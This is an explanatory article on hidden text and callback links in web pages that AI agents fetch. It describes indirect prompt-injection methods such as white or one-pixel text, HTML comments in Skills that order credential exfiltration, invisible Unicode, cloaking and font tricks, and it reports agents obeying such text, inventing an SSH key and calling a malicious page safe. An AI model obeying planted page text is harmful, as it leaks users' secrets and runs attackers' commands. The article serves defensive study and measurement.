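# Hidden links and embedded instructions in web pages that AI agents read

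## Agents, fetched pages and injected instructions

A web page can contain text that software receives but human visitors never see. If that text includes a link or an instruction, a language model reading the page for a user may act on it. The model may request an address that the page's author controls, which gives the author a record of the visit, or hand over material that the user meant to keep private. The people who plant such text include attackers, site owners who want to steer automated visitors, and researchers who want to study them.

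An agent is a language model that can use tools while it works on a task for someone, for example to fetch a page or run a command. Its fetch tool requests a web address and returns the content as text. The system prompt contains the standing instructions of the operator, the company or developer that runs the product, and comes before the user's messages in the model's input. Coding agents, which read, write and run software for developers, fetch a lot of technical documentation, so even an ordinary request can bring a stranger's text into the model's input.

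### From a question to the next tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent how to authenticate with a software library. The library may have changed since the model's training data was collected, so the agent looks up the current documentation. At this point the model's input contains the system prompt and the developer's question. The model produces a tool call, a short structured text that names the fetch tool and an address, and the program that runs the model sends the request to the website.

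Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes how one such tool works. The company's model, Claude, decides when to fetch a page based on the prompt and the addresses available to it. The service retrieves the full text of the page and returns it as a tool result, along with the address and the time of retrieval. The page is then in the same input as the system prompt and the user's question, and can be much longer than both. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page of 100 kB contains about 25,000 tokens, the word fragments into which a model divides text. That is perhaps a thousand times the length of the question that prompted the fetch.

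Products differ in how much of a fetched page reaches the model. The newest version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude write code that filters the page before it enters the input. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), in October 2025 the company's coding agent, Claude Code, instead converted the page to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with punctuation. It then cut the result at 100 KB and ran it through a small, fast model. In such a design, an instruction in the page must pass through the small model before it can reach the one that holds the developer's task.

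Once the page is in its input, the model chooses whether to answer, fetch another page or start on the code. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code lists tools that edit files and run shell commands on the developer's system. Both need permission in manual mode, except for a set of read-only commands. On several paid plans, however, sessions start in an automatic mode in which a classifier makes most of these decisions, so the developer may approve few steps.

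The agent's next call may also follow a link. Anthropic restricts its fetch tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, to guard against data theft, but addresses inside a fetched page count, so the tool may request a link that the page's author planted. If the link is a callback address, which the author controls and monitors, the request leaves a record that something read the page.

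### Why text in a page can work as an instruction

Developers of chat models use role tags to mark which parts of the input are the system prompt, the user's message and the output of a tool. A fetched page is tagged as tool output, and training is supposed to teach the model to use such text as information and never obey it. However, this is a convention the model has learned, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

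Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine cannot interpret it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without inherently distinguishing data from instructions. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

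Experiments on the models' internal workings support him. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models identify the source of a text by its tag or by its style. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Under the correct tags, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the style of these passages overrode the tags, and they still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

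The same measure predicted whether injections would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% in the group where they measured the most. Models do ignore many plain commands. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user request in a page that an agent had to summarise, all but one of the models complied in 0–2% of runs, while the exception, gpt-oss-20b, complied in 26%. The researchers suspect that models resist such commands more because they are familiar with known attacks than because they correctly identify who is speaking. If so, models will be least resistant to wording they have not seen in training.

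Indirect prompt injection is the placing of an instruction in content that a model reads while working, whereas in direct injection the user types the instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first academic paper to describe it. The term "prompt injection" dated only from 2022, and researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model which retrieves documents also takes in text from people who have no access to the system. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open beside it, and found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They wrote that for a model of this kind, processing retrieved text is like running a stranger's code, and the comparison still holds although the products they attacked are no longer in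 use.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also attribute the weakness to mixing developers' instructions with other people's data in one natural-language input. They add that the risk is greater with agents. A hostile text might slant a chatbot's answer, but it can also influence which pages an agent visits and which tools it selects. The definition of injection includes visible text, and hiding the text only makes a person less likely to notice it.

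The boundary is especially hard to draw in documentation, which consists largely of instructions that the developer wants the agent to carry out, such as installing a package, setting a variable or sending a request in a particular form. An agent that ignored every instruction in a fetched page could not answer the developer's question. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the task, using the same model that reads the page.

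### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Many programs request pages with no user waiting for the result. Crawlers, for example, collect pages for an index or a training set. According to Chahal's *How to track AI traffic to your documentation*, a guide from the documentation host Mintlify, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot gather material that may go into model development, while OAI-SearchBot builds an index for AI search. A crawler that only stores a page has no access to a private conversation, so an injected instruction can extract little then, though the text may later reach a model through the index.

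User-triggered fetchers request a page to answer a question someone has just asked a chat assistant. They identify themselves with names such as ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User, and their requests come from the provider's servers. The page is then added to the model's input, which may already contain the user's private messages. Agents with tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor, also fetch pages for a user, but they can then change files and run commands on the machine the user is working on.

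Site owners tell these visitors apart mainly by the user-agent header, a line in each request in which the client names itself. To test how informative this header is, Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, gave nine coding agents and six chat assistants the same prompt, to get documentation from a site built for the study, and logged their requests in February and March 2026. The chat assistants usually named their provider or product. Most of the coding agents gave only the name of a browser or a generic software library. Claude Code appeared as "axios", and Cline and Junie appeared as "curl", a common command-line program.

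These names change from one version to the next. Evil Martians' *Which AI actually reads your site?* (2026), based on requests to the software consultancy's own website in September and October, counts Claude Code under the name Claude-User. Anthropic's chat assistant also uses that name and sent about one in ten of the requests. Anyone can also copy a name. About 650 requests that carried the names of AI products were for files that typically hold passwords and keys. Evil Martians attributes these to ordinary vulnerability scanning in disguise.

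### Who reads documentation

Google Analytics and similar services count visits with a script in the page. When the visitor's browser runs it, the script reports a pageview with details of the session and device. Most agents never run the script because they only request the page and take the text from the server's reply. Of the nine coding agents that Borysenko tested, only Aider and OpenCode used a full browser that runs scripts before reading the page. All fifteen tools made between one and four requests per prompt, so their visits also lack the clicks and page-to-page paths that site owners use to judge interest.

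Analytics usually miss an assistant's reading of a page, though they record a referral when a person clicks a link in the assistant's answer. Server logs, and the logs of the content delivery networks in front of many servers, record each request that reaches them whether or not a script runs, and counts of agent traffic are based on these logs.

Mintlify, which hosts documentation for software companies, published one of the largest counts of AI agent traffic. In an April 2026 analysis, its co-founder Han Wang sorted about 790 million requests from 30 days by user-agent header. Coding agents and other AI tools made 45.3% of the requests, and browsers made 45.8%. The remaining 8.9% came from crawlers and miscellaneous programs. Claude Code and Cursor accounted for more than 95% of the identified agent traffic. The count leaves out OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which sent no identifiable header,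 so the true share of agents was probably higher.

GitBook, a rival host, found a different mix of agents. Its *Research* (2026) covers one week of traffic to the documentation sites it hosts, where ChatGPT made 54% of the agents' requests and coding agents made less than 7%. GitBook attributes this to its customers, who publish help centres and internal knowledge bases as well as technical references.

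| Who counted | Sites and period | Agents | People | Gaps in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Mintlify-hosted documentation, 30 days | 357.6 million requests | 361.7 million browser requests | Codex and other agents without an identifiable header |
| GitBook | GitBook-hosted documentation, 27 April to 3 May 2026 | 23.8 million page views | 22.2 million page views | About 22% of agent traffic carries no name; crawlers form a separate group |
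| Evil Martians | The company's own site, September and October 2026 | 61,700 requests | 84,000 pageviews | Crawlers, bare programs such as curl, and people who block scripts |

Evil Martians' count is much smaller than the others, but it separates software acting for a person from software filling an index. The consultancy left out more than 143,000 requests from AI companies' crawlers, which would have far outnumbered those from agents. It also left out simple programs such as curl, so it would have missed Cline and Junie if they still behaved as they did in Borysenko's test. Its count of human visitors is too low because it relies on a browser script, which some visitors block. The mix also shifted quickly, with requests from ChatGPT's fetcher falling by 92% between the May–July measurement and the autumn one, though nothing had changed on the site to explain the drop.

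Mintlify has since reported much higher shares. Yang (2026), in *The state of docs traffic*, put agents at 66% of measured traffic in July, and Mintlify's live page, *The internet is being read by agents*, showed 78.1% in November. Neither figure continues Wang's series. Both compare page loads reported by a browser script with requests recorded by the server, and both count any request for a machine-readable version of a page as agent traffic. Yang also lists GPTBot and ClaudeBot among the signatures Mintlify recognises, so the total may include crawlers. Mintlify and GitBook both sell features for serving agents and have a commercial interest in high figures.

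Request counts also overstate how much agents read, because agents often guess page addresses. Yang describes a Mintlify benchmark of 2,400 runs in which coding agents working from ordinary HTML pages requested an average of 2.23 missing pages per retrieval, and the server logs each of those requests.

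## Text that software reads and people do not see

A browser receives a web page as source code and turns it into a picture. It first parses the HTML, the markup language of web pages, into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). It then applies the page's style rules, written in a language called CSS, to set each element's colour, size and position, and paints the result on the screen. A person sees only this result, but a program can take the text from an earlier stage, which may still include comments, labels for other software and sentences that the style rules hide.

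Many fetch tools read a page's source code without rendering it. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts agents that operate a browser into DOM-based agents, which parse the DOM tree, vision-based agents, which use annotated screenshots, and hybrids, which do both. Some agents can therefore read a hidden sentence that others miss.

### One page read in four ways

The short page below has a white background. Each part contains a different marker word, so it is easy to tell which parts reach a reader.

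```html
<head>
  <meta name="description" content="The metadata word is cobalt.">
</head>
<body>
  <p>Requests time out after 30 seconds. The visible word is maple.</p>
  <p style="color:white; font-size:1px">The white-text word is amber.</p>
  <!-- The comment word is birch. -->
</body>
```

A raw HTML fetch returns the file as the server sent it, with all four words. An HTML-to-Markdown converter keeps what looks like readable content and drops most of the surrounding code. It keeps "maple", and it also keeps "amber" because a simple converter does not work out the text's size or colour. It usually drops "birch" and "cobalt".

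The usual function for extracting text in a browser, innerText, applies the page's style rules and leaves out elements that they remove from display. White one-pixel text still counts as displayed, so innerText also returns "amber". A screenshot shows only "maple".

| Part of the page | Raw HTML fetch | HTML-to-Markdown converter | Browser's text extraction | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
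| White one-pixel sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HTML comment | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Metadata field | Yes | Usually not | No | No |

Using screenshots protects an agent only from text that is also invisible to people. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that instructions in ordinary comments and reviews reach every kind of agent, and that agents working from screenshots can also pick up instructions from text inside images.

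The converter column is the least certain because products use different converters. In *llms.txt has a delivery problem*, the software developer Caio Pizzol tested two of them with a page containing 15 unique strings, each embedded in the HTML in a different way. A plain request returned all 15. He then asked GPT-4.1-mini with OpenAI's web search and Claude Haiku with Anthropic's fetch tool to list every string they could find. Both found the same five, all in the body of the page.

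Writesonic, which sells software that tracks how AI assistants describe brands, ran a larger test in March 2026. It planted 62 invented words in one page and asked six assistants to report them. ChatGPT found the fewest, 13, and Grok the most, 22. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini read the HTML without running scripts, while Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok ran them and then waited between half a second and three seconds for new content. Resoneo's *AI Search crawler test results* groups the six assistants the same way but puts Copilot's wait at about 53 milliseconds, a tenth of Writesonic's figure for Copilot.

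*Can AI Assistants Actually Read Your Documentation?* describes similar tests by Arcjet, which makes security software for developers. Arcjet generated small pages containing unique codes, asked each assistant which codes it could find, and recorded the assistant's requests. One page had a code in plain HTML, as a control, and another in an element that the style rules removed from display. GitHub Copilot's #fetch command, which retrieves a page for the coding assistant, consistently reported the control code and never the hidden one. Arcjet had expected most assistants to read raw HTML, and concluded that #fetch probably applies the style rules and strips hidden elements.

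In all of these tests, a reported code is stronger evidence than a missing one. An assistant can hardly guess an invented word, so if it reports the word, the text reached the model. If the assistant doesn't report the word, the tool may have removed the text, or the model may have received it but not mentioned it. Arcjet describes its results as early and in need of more validation.

### Tiny, white and off-screen text

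A browser lays out text the same way even when people can't see it because the letters are one pixel high, match the background or lie outside the window. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a method for detecting hidden prompts in documents, lists several ways to hide text, including putting black text on a black page and placing text underneath an image. Many academic papers have contained prompts in white text, apparently meant for language models that review manuscripts. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus hid a callback address in one-pixel text.

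Web developers use nearly the same technique for accessibility. The styling libraries Bootstrap and Tailwind include a class called sr-only, which shrinks an element to a single pixel. Sighted visitors do not see the text, but screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, receive it. In Pizzol's test, this was one of the five methods of hiding text that let it reach both models. He then added an sr-only description of himself to his home page, and all five terms he checked for reached both models. A tool that discarded every one-pixel element would also discard text meant for blind visitors.

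Text that reaches a model does not necessarily influence its answer. *How I Rickrolled an AI* describes a mock history page about George Washington, with paragraphs about an invented scholar hidden outside the visible area. The summarising service tldrthis.com presented the scholar as real, and every study question it generated from the most successful version of the page drew on the hidden text. ChatGPT was harder to mislead. An early version of the page combined more than 30 hiding techniques, many of them carrying commands, and ChatGPT described it as a test page for adversarial content instead of summarising it as history.

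The account is less clear about how much of the hidden text ChatGPT received. Its author first concluded that ChatGPT read all of it, because ChatGPT could list every hidden block on request, but later wrote that ChatGPT filters off-screen content. In another run, ChatGPT named a scholar who appeared nowhere on the page, so its reports of what it had read were not reliable.

### Hidden elements

Style rules can also hide a whole element. Setting display:none removes it from the layout, so the browser paints nothing and screen readers skip it. With visibility:hidden, the browser leaves an empty space where the text would be, and with opacity:0 it makes the text fully transparent. HTML also has elements that are hidden by default, such as collapsed sections that open on a click and noscript blocks, which browsers show only when scripts are off.

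A converter that ignores style rules treats hidden text as ordinary text. In Writesonic's test, all six assistants reported the words under visibility:hidden and opacity:0, and five reported the word under display:none. The two models Pizzol tested also found text under display:none, in a collapsed section and in a noscript block. Arcjet's result for GitHub Copilot differs, but it does not necessarily conflict with the others, because GitHub Copilot is a different product from the Microsoft Copilot that Writesonic tested, and such tools can change without notice.

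Websites often hide menus, tabs and answers until a visitor clicks to open them, so an agent that skipped hidden text could miss documentation the developer needs. The converter keeps this text, which makes the agent more useful but also lets through sentences that visitors can't reveal by clicking.

### HTML comments

An HTML comment is text between two markers that tell the browser not to display it. Programmers use comments to leave notes for each other. In both Pizzol's and Writesonic's tests, the assistants reported none of the words in comments because the tools removed comments during conversion. So a payload in a comment on an ordinary web page will often not reach the model.

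Agents also read many files in raw form. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a person sees a formatted page, while most agents receive the Markdown source, including comments that the page does not show. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the README files, which introduce a project to visitors, of the two million most-starred repositories. They found hidden text directed at AI in 107 repositories, most of it not malicious. In 105 of these, the text was in an HTML comment. One used an element hidden with CSS, and one used invisible Unicode characters. The researchers attribute the prevalence of comments to convenience, because a comment needs no styling or special characters and does not stand out among the many ordinary ones.

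The same text in a README can be hidden in one place and visible in another. GitHub removes inline style rules, so text hidden by them becomes visible there. Package registries, documentation sites and code editor previews apply the rules, so the text stays hidden.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, tested a hidden comment in a Skill, a Markdown file that tells an agent which tools it has and how to use them. A person who reviewed the Skill as a formatted page would miss the comment, but the model would receive it in the raw file. The researchers compared a clean Skill with a copy that had the comment added at the end. In the test, the user made a harmless request to format some code. The comment gave high-priority instructions to list the machine's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys, to read credential files and to send data to an outside address.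 The researchers counted the attack as successful if the model's output named any of the three tools these instructions required.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. Both models named at least one of the tools when the Skill contained the comment, but none when it didn't. The researchers then added a defensive system prompt instructing the models to treat Skills as untrusted, not to read or send sensitive data without the user's authorisation, and to report hidden instructions. With this prompt, both models stopped proposing the tools and said they would ignore the suspicious text.

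The paper gives a single yes or no for each model and condition and does not report the number of runs, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. An attack could count as a success even if no tool ran. The defended condition combined the prompt with blocks on access to sensitive files and environment variables, and the researchers did not test the prompt alone. The prompt is still the more likely explanation for the change, because the blocks act on a tool call only after the model has written it, and the measure depended on what the model wrote.

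### Metadata, alt text and structured data

A page also contains text meant for other software. Metadata fields in the head of the file describe the page to search engines and social networks. Alt text describes an image to people who cannot see it, and aria-label attributes name buttons and other controls for screen readers. JSON-LD blocks list facts such as a product's price in a form that search engines can process. Most visitors see none of this except the page title, which appears in the browser tab.

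Little of this text reached the assistants that Writesonic tested. Five of the six reported the word in the page title, but none reported the words in the description field or the JSON-LD block. Only Claude, Gemini and Copilot reported alt text. The two models that Pizzol tested also missed the metadata, the JSON-LD and the aria-label text. In the experiment with the invented scholar, hidden text placed only in comments, metadata and similar places did not affect ChatGPT's summary.

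Other systems do pass such fields to the model. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites an experiment by Verma and Yadav (2025) on 280 static web pages. Instructions in metadata, aria-label attributes and other HTML elements changed 15% to 29% of the summaries, depending on the model. The survey also cites successful attacks on agents that read the accessibility tree, the version of a page that a browser prepares for screen readers. These agents receive aria-label text by design, whereas the converters in Pizzol's test removed it.

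### Invisible Unicode characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character in digital text a number, includes characters with no visible shape. Some have ordinary uses, such as controlling how Persian letters join or combining several emoji into one. An author can use them to spell out a hidden message inside a normal sentence. The browser doesn't display these characters, but they stay in the text when a program extracts it or a person copies it.

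Graves (2026) tested two such codes in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. The first writes each letter as eight invisible characters, with a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1, so a 12-character message takes 96. The second uses Unicode's Tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic keyboard characters, so each hidden letter takes only one.

These characters can survive publication on large sites. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), researchers put 130 invisible characters into text on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. All four sites preserved every character, although some appeared in altered form in the page source. Among PDF viewers, Gmail's recovered all 20 characters tested, Acrobat Reader recovered 6 and Firefox recovered none.

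A model that receives hidden characters may not decode them. Graves gave five models 30 trivia questions containing a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and collected 8,308 answers, including controls without hidden text. When the models had no hint about the encoding and no tool for running programs, they followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. With such a tool but no hint, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and encoding. When the system prompt also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding, since the model could write a short program to decode the message. Claude Opus 4 handled Tag characters best, while GPT-5.2 decoded zero-width characters but almost never decoded Tag characters.

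A web page's author cannot write the agent's system prompt, so the low rates better indicate what invisible characters can do on their own. These characters also appear to be rarely used. Nakibly and Babo found them in 1,777 of the two million README files and decoded every case by hand. Almost all were legitimate, and only one contained an instruction aimed at an agent reading the file.

### Separate versions and cloaking

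Some sites keep two versions of a page, one in HTML for people and one in Markdown for software. A request can include an Accept header listing the formats the client wants, and the server can use it to choose a version. Many websites now do this, according to the Chrome Web Store listing for *See it as an LLM*, a browser extension that requests pages under different headers, but the listing gives no count. A person using a browser normally receives only the HTML, so a site can put text in the Markdown version without disguising it. Mintlify, for example, adds a block of instructions for agents to documentation it hosts.

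Publishing a separate file is not enough to make agents read it. Many sites now offer llms.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address that describes the site to language models. Pizzol cites the server logs of Dries Buytaert, who counted 52 requests for his file in a month, all from tools that audit sites for search engines. Across the websites hosted by Buytaert's company, Acquia, about 5,000 of 400 million requests were for llms.txt. To reach most agents, the server has to send the text in reply to a request for the ordinary page.

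Cloaking is the deceptive practice of showing software one version of a page and people another. Sites first used it to mislead search engines, showing their crawlers a page full of keywords and showing people something else. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) applies the idea to agents. The server looks for signs that software is making the request. The user-agent header may name an AI product, or the request may come from a data centre when most people connect from home. If the client runs scripts, the server can also check for traces of automation software, an implausible screen size or form fields that fill instantly. When the signs point to an agent, the server sends a hostile version of the page. Everyone else, including security scanners and visitors it cannot identify, gets the normal page.

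The hostile version might look identical to the normal page but contain a hidden payload, or it might be a different page altogether. Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, tested the second kind. He built a small internal site with documentation for an API, an interface through which programs use a service. When the server detected an agent, it sent a fake request to authenticate with a secret key from the user's machine, including the command that would print the key. He ran the test in the coding agent Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

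Zychlinski does not report how many runs the test included or which signs the server used to recognise Cursor. He controlled both the site and the agent, so the test does not show how reliably a public site could tell agents from people. He also did not compare the result with the same request on a page that everyone could see. The agents may have complied because these models, all from 2025, treated a plausible login step in documentation as legitimate. In that case, cloaking would have hidden the request from people without making the agents more likely to obey it.

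Later measurements show that a server can easily recognise some agents from their first request. Several coding agents in Borysenko's test, for example, gave the name of a generic program instead of a browser. Some chat assistants are harder to identify. Writesonic found that DeepSeek's requests looked like they came from Firefox and Copilot's from Chrome, while Grok used more than 100 changing addresses.

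The FP-Agent experiments are the most detailed evidence on whether a site can recognize agents that operate a full browser. Wang and colleagues recorded seven such agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The browser's technical features were of limited use for identifying agents, especially when several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. A classifier trained on the recordings detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. Typing and scrolling happen only after the server has sent the page, so a site that relied on them would have to insert the hostile text later with a script.

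### Text that people see and the machine reader does not

Software can also miss text that people see. Style rules can add words to a page that are not in its HTML body, and almost none of these words reached the assistants in Writesonic's test. Roy Paz of the browser-security company LayerX used a custom font to create a larger mismatch between source code and screen. A font file determines which shape the browser draws for each character, and his font matched characters with the wrong shapes, so it worked like a simple substitution cipher.

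The source code of Paz's test page contained readable fan fiction about a video game and a passage of apparent gibberish. The browser displayed the gibberish as clear instructions, and following them would have given an attacker control of the visitor's computer. The page shrank the fan fiction to one pixel and matched its color to the background, so visitors saw only the instructions. In December 2025, Paz asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, whether the page was safe. All of them missed the instructions and said the page posed no security concern.

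Paz claims that the technique can compromise "every AI system in the market", but he tested only assistants that parse HTML without fully rendering the page. An agent that looked at a screenshot would see the same instructions as the user. LayerX reported the problem to the vendors, and most rejected it as social engineering (manipulating people), which their security programmes exclude. Google gave the report a high priority, then closed it. According to LayerX, only Microsoft fully addressed the problem.

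A font can also hide instructions from people. Franklin and colleagues cite work by Xiong and others (2025), who changed the shapes in a font so that people could not read a malicious prompt but language models still could.

### The "AI Agent Traps" classification

Franklin and colleagues group attacks on agents into six classes by what they target. Content injection traps target what the agent perceives, semantic manipulation traps target its reasoning, cognitive state traps target its memory and learning, and behavioural control traps target its actions. Systemic traps exploit interactions among many agents, and human-in-the-loop traps use an agent to mislead the person supervising it.

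Most methods for hiding text are forms of content injection, which has four subtypes. Web-standard obfuscation covers styled text, hidden elements, comments and metadata. Dynamic cloaking covers Zychlinski's attack. Steganographic payloads are instructions encoded in the data of an image or other media file. Syntactic masking uses the syntax of a formatting language such as Markdown or LaTeX, for example by putting an instruction in a link's text when a security filter checks only the address. None of these definitions clearly covers invisible Unicode characters, which are among the best-known ways to hide text from people.

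The classes overlap because hiding a payload and acting on it are different steps. The comment in *When Skills Lie* is content injection because of where it is hidden, and it is also a data exfiltration trap, a kind of behavioural control, because it requests passwords and keys. The LayerX page comes closest to a human-in-the-loop trap, since the assistant's reassurance might persuade the user to run the commands.

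The evidence for the six classes of trap is uneven. The paper describes some content injection and behavioural control traps as better understood, and calls systemic and human-in-the-loop traps more theoretical. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks.

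## How a callback address records a reading, and what the record proves

To test whether a model received hidden text, the author of a web page usually hides a callback address in the page and watches the server for requests to that address. The author relies on this indirect test because they cannot see inside a visitor's software.

### From token to log entry

The server makes a token for one page or one visit, usually a random string too long to guess. It puts the token into an address that the page's author controls and adds that address to the page as hidden text. When something requests the address, the server returns a harmless reply and logs the request. The author looks up the token to find which page or visit the address came from.

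An entry in the log might look like this (the values are invented):

```
2026-10-02 14:07:31   203.0.113.25   GET /reader-check?id=k7f29q&name=   curl/8.4.0
```

The log entry contains the time, the IP address of the machine that sent the request, the requested address and the user-agent header. The parameters follow the question mark. Here "id" holds the token, and "name" is a blank for the page's reader to fill in, which this visitor left empty.

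Ordinary server logs already contain these details, and Google's *Crawling December* (2024) recommends them as the best way to see what the company's search crawler requests.

A single token for a whole page is simple to make because every visitor receives the same file, but it cannot tie a callback to a particular visit. To do that, the server has to generate a new token each time it sends the page. Even then, a cache between the server and its visitors can store one copy of the page and give everyone the same token.

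The callback may also come late. An agent that follows a link during a task normally does so within seconds or minutes, but a crawler may store the link first and request it later. Gary Illyes of Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doesn't Technically Follow Links, It Extracts, Collects & Checks Later*, says crawlers see a link and eventually go back to it. The later request may come from another IP address and lack the Referer header, which names the page that contained the link. In that case, only the token connects the later request to the original request for the page.

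A request's IP address can confirm some claims of identity. Google publishes the ranges its crawlers use, and OpenAI publishes separate lists for its training crawler, its search crawler and the fetcher that serves ChatGPT users. A request labelled GPTBot that comes from outside the published ranges is probably an imitation. A coding agent on a developer's own computer often uses the developer's connection, and in that case no public list can confirm the agent's identity.

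### Four grades of evidence

The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the request a visitor could have produced without understanding the page.

| What the log contains | What it shows | How it could happen without a model |
|---|---|---|
| A fetch of the page | Software received the file, including the hidden text | A crawler stores the file |
| A request for the planted address | Software found the address and tried it | A program searches the source for anything that looks like an address |
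| A fixed parameter, sent as instructed | Software returned a value that the page specified | A program copies an address that already contains the value |
| A correctly filled blank | Something supplied a suitable value that the page did not contain | A person answers, or a scanner guesses |

A fixed parameter printed inside the callback address adds no evidence to a bare request, because any program that copies the address will also send the parameter. It is evidence of reading only when the page gives the address in one place and describes the parameter in words elsewhere, so that the visitor has to combine them.

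A page uses a blank to request information it does not contain, such as the reader's name or reason for visiting. The answer may be false. In *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), Thinkst, which sells decoy systems for detecting intruders, describes a decoy web service that sits inside a company's network. The service offers to help any agent an attacker has sent there and asks it questions. When it asked one agent for its SSH key, which would have helped identify the machine, the agent invented one. The reply showed that something had processed the question, but the invented key was useless for tracing the attacker.

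Thinkst reports that agents interacted with its decoys in 100% of its internal tests, across several open and commercial models. Those agents were exploring a network for things to attack, so a service that offered help suited their task. The figure does not apply to an agent reading a page to answer a developer's question.

Some tests look for evidence in the model's answer instead of the server log. In July 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* used fake review pages for an invented brand of earbuds. Each page contained a unique reference string, which would show that an assistant had fetched the page if it appeared in the answer. A hidden instruction told the assistant to praise the earbuds and end its answer with a separate verification tag. An assistant that reported the reference string without the tag had read the page but not obeyed the instruction.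 A callback address cannot distinguish that assistant from one that never read the page, because neither sends a request to the address.

### Monperrus's experiment

In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) hid instructions in pages on his personal site from 12 to 23 April 2026. The pages contained one of three payloads, chosen at random, in white one-pixel text. Each payload told the agent to request a script on his server with a fixed identifier for the payload and the agent's own name, which the agent had to fill in. He counted a request with both as full confirmation and a request with only the identifier as partial confirmation.

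One payload was a plain English sentence that told agents where to get the author's full profile. Another imitated a reminder from the agent's own software. The third repeated the request in three machine formats, modelled on those used with Claude, OpenAI's models and the coding agent OpenCode.

The script logged 59 requests. Monperrus excluded 11 as his own testing, leaving 48 from outside. Of these, 11 included a payload's identifier, but none of those also included a name. One request included the name "claude" without an identifier. He attributes five more to Bytespider, the crawler of the Chinese company ByteDance, which requested the address without the identifier. Another 32 had no parameters, including many from a burst of scanner traffic on 18 April.

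The published totals differ slightly. The categories add up to 49 external requests, one more than the stated 48. A second breakdown gives ten requests with the identifier instead of 11, and a total of 47. Bytespider's count is five in one place and four in another. None of these differences changes the finding that there were no full confirmations.

Monperrus also does not explain some of the 11 partial confirmations. GPTBot sent four of the 11, and Baiduspider, the Chinese search company Baidu's crawler, sent three. By subtraction, the other four came from a client that identified itself as Firefox, and all four carried the identifier of the fake reminder. They could have come from an agent using a browser, a scanner using a browser's name, or a person who opened the page's source and tried the address.

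Monperrus had to stop on 23 April, after an unknown third party reported the hidden text to his hosting provider as a policy violation. He objected that the text did no harm beyond logging a request. The results do not include the number of agents that read the pages during those 11 days, so the absence of full confirmations does not show how often agents obeyed the text.

### Did GPTBot carry out the instruction?

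Monperrus writes that GPTBot "executed all three injection styles". It returned the identifier of every payload but never supplied a name, either leaving it blank or sending back the placeholder "{agent-name}" unchanged. On one page it did both within 30 seconds, which Monperrus took as a sign that the system was trying to fill in the value but could not.

Mechanical link-following is a simpler explanation for the same requests. Search crawlers have long tried addresses that are not proper links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Discover URLs In Form Action Attributes & Text Files* (2021) quotes Google's John Mueller, who replied to a question about addresses in web forms that the company's crawler "might recognize something as a URL and just check to see if it works".

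An experiment in August 2024 used conditions similar to those of Monperrus's machine-format payload. The web host Vercel and the consultancy MERJ put new addresses in a block of JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, on a page that Google already crawled. Sysdesign-wiki reports that Googlebot found and visited the addresses. It picked out strings that looked like addresses and did not need to interpret the data around them.

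GPTBot's requests fit this kind of extraction. Curly braces are not valid in a web address unless they are encoded, so a program that stops copying at the first invalid character would cut the address off just before the placeholder and send the request with the blank unfilled. A program that accepts invalid characters would copy the placeholder too. The double request came from the payload that repeated the address in several formats, which gave an extractor more than one version to find.

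Monperrus accepted this explanation for Bytespider. Two of its requests ended with a quotation mark and braces left over from the JSON, so he concluded that Bytespider had extracted the address without acting on the instruction. GPTBot's unchanged placeholder is a similar leftover.

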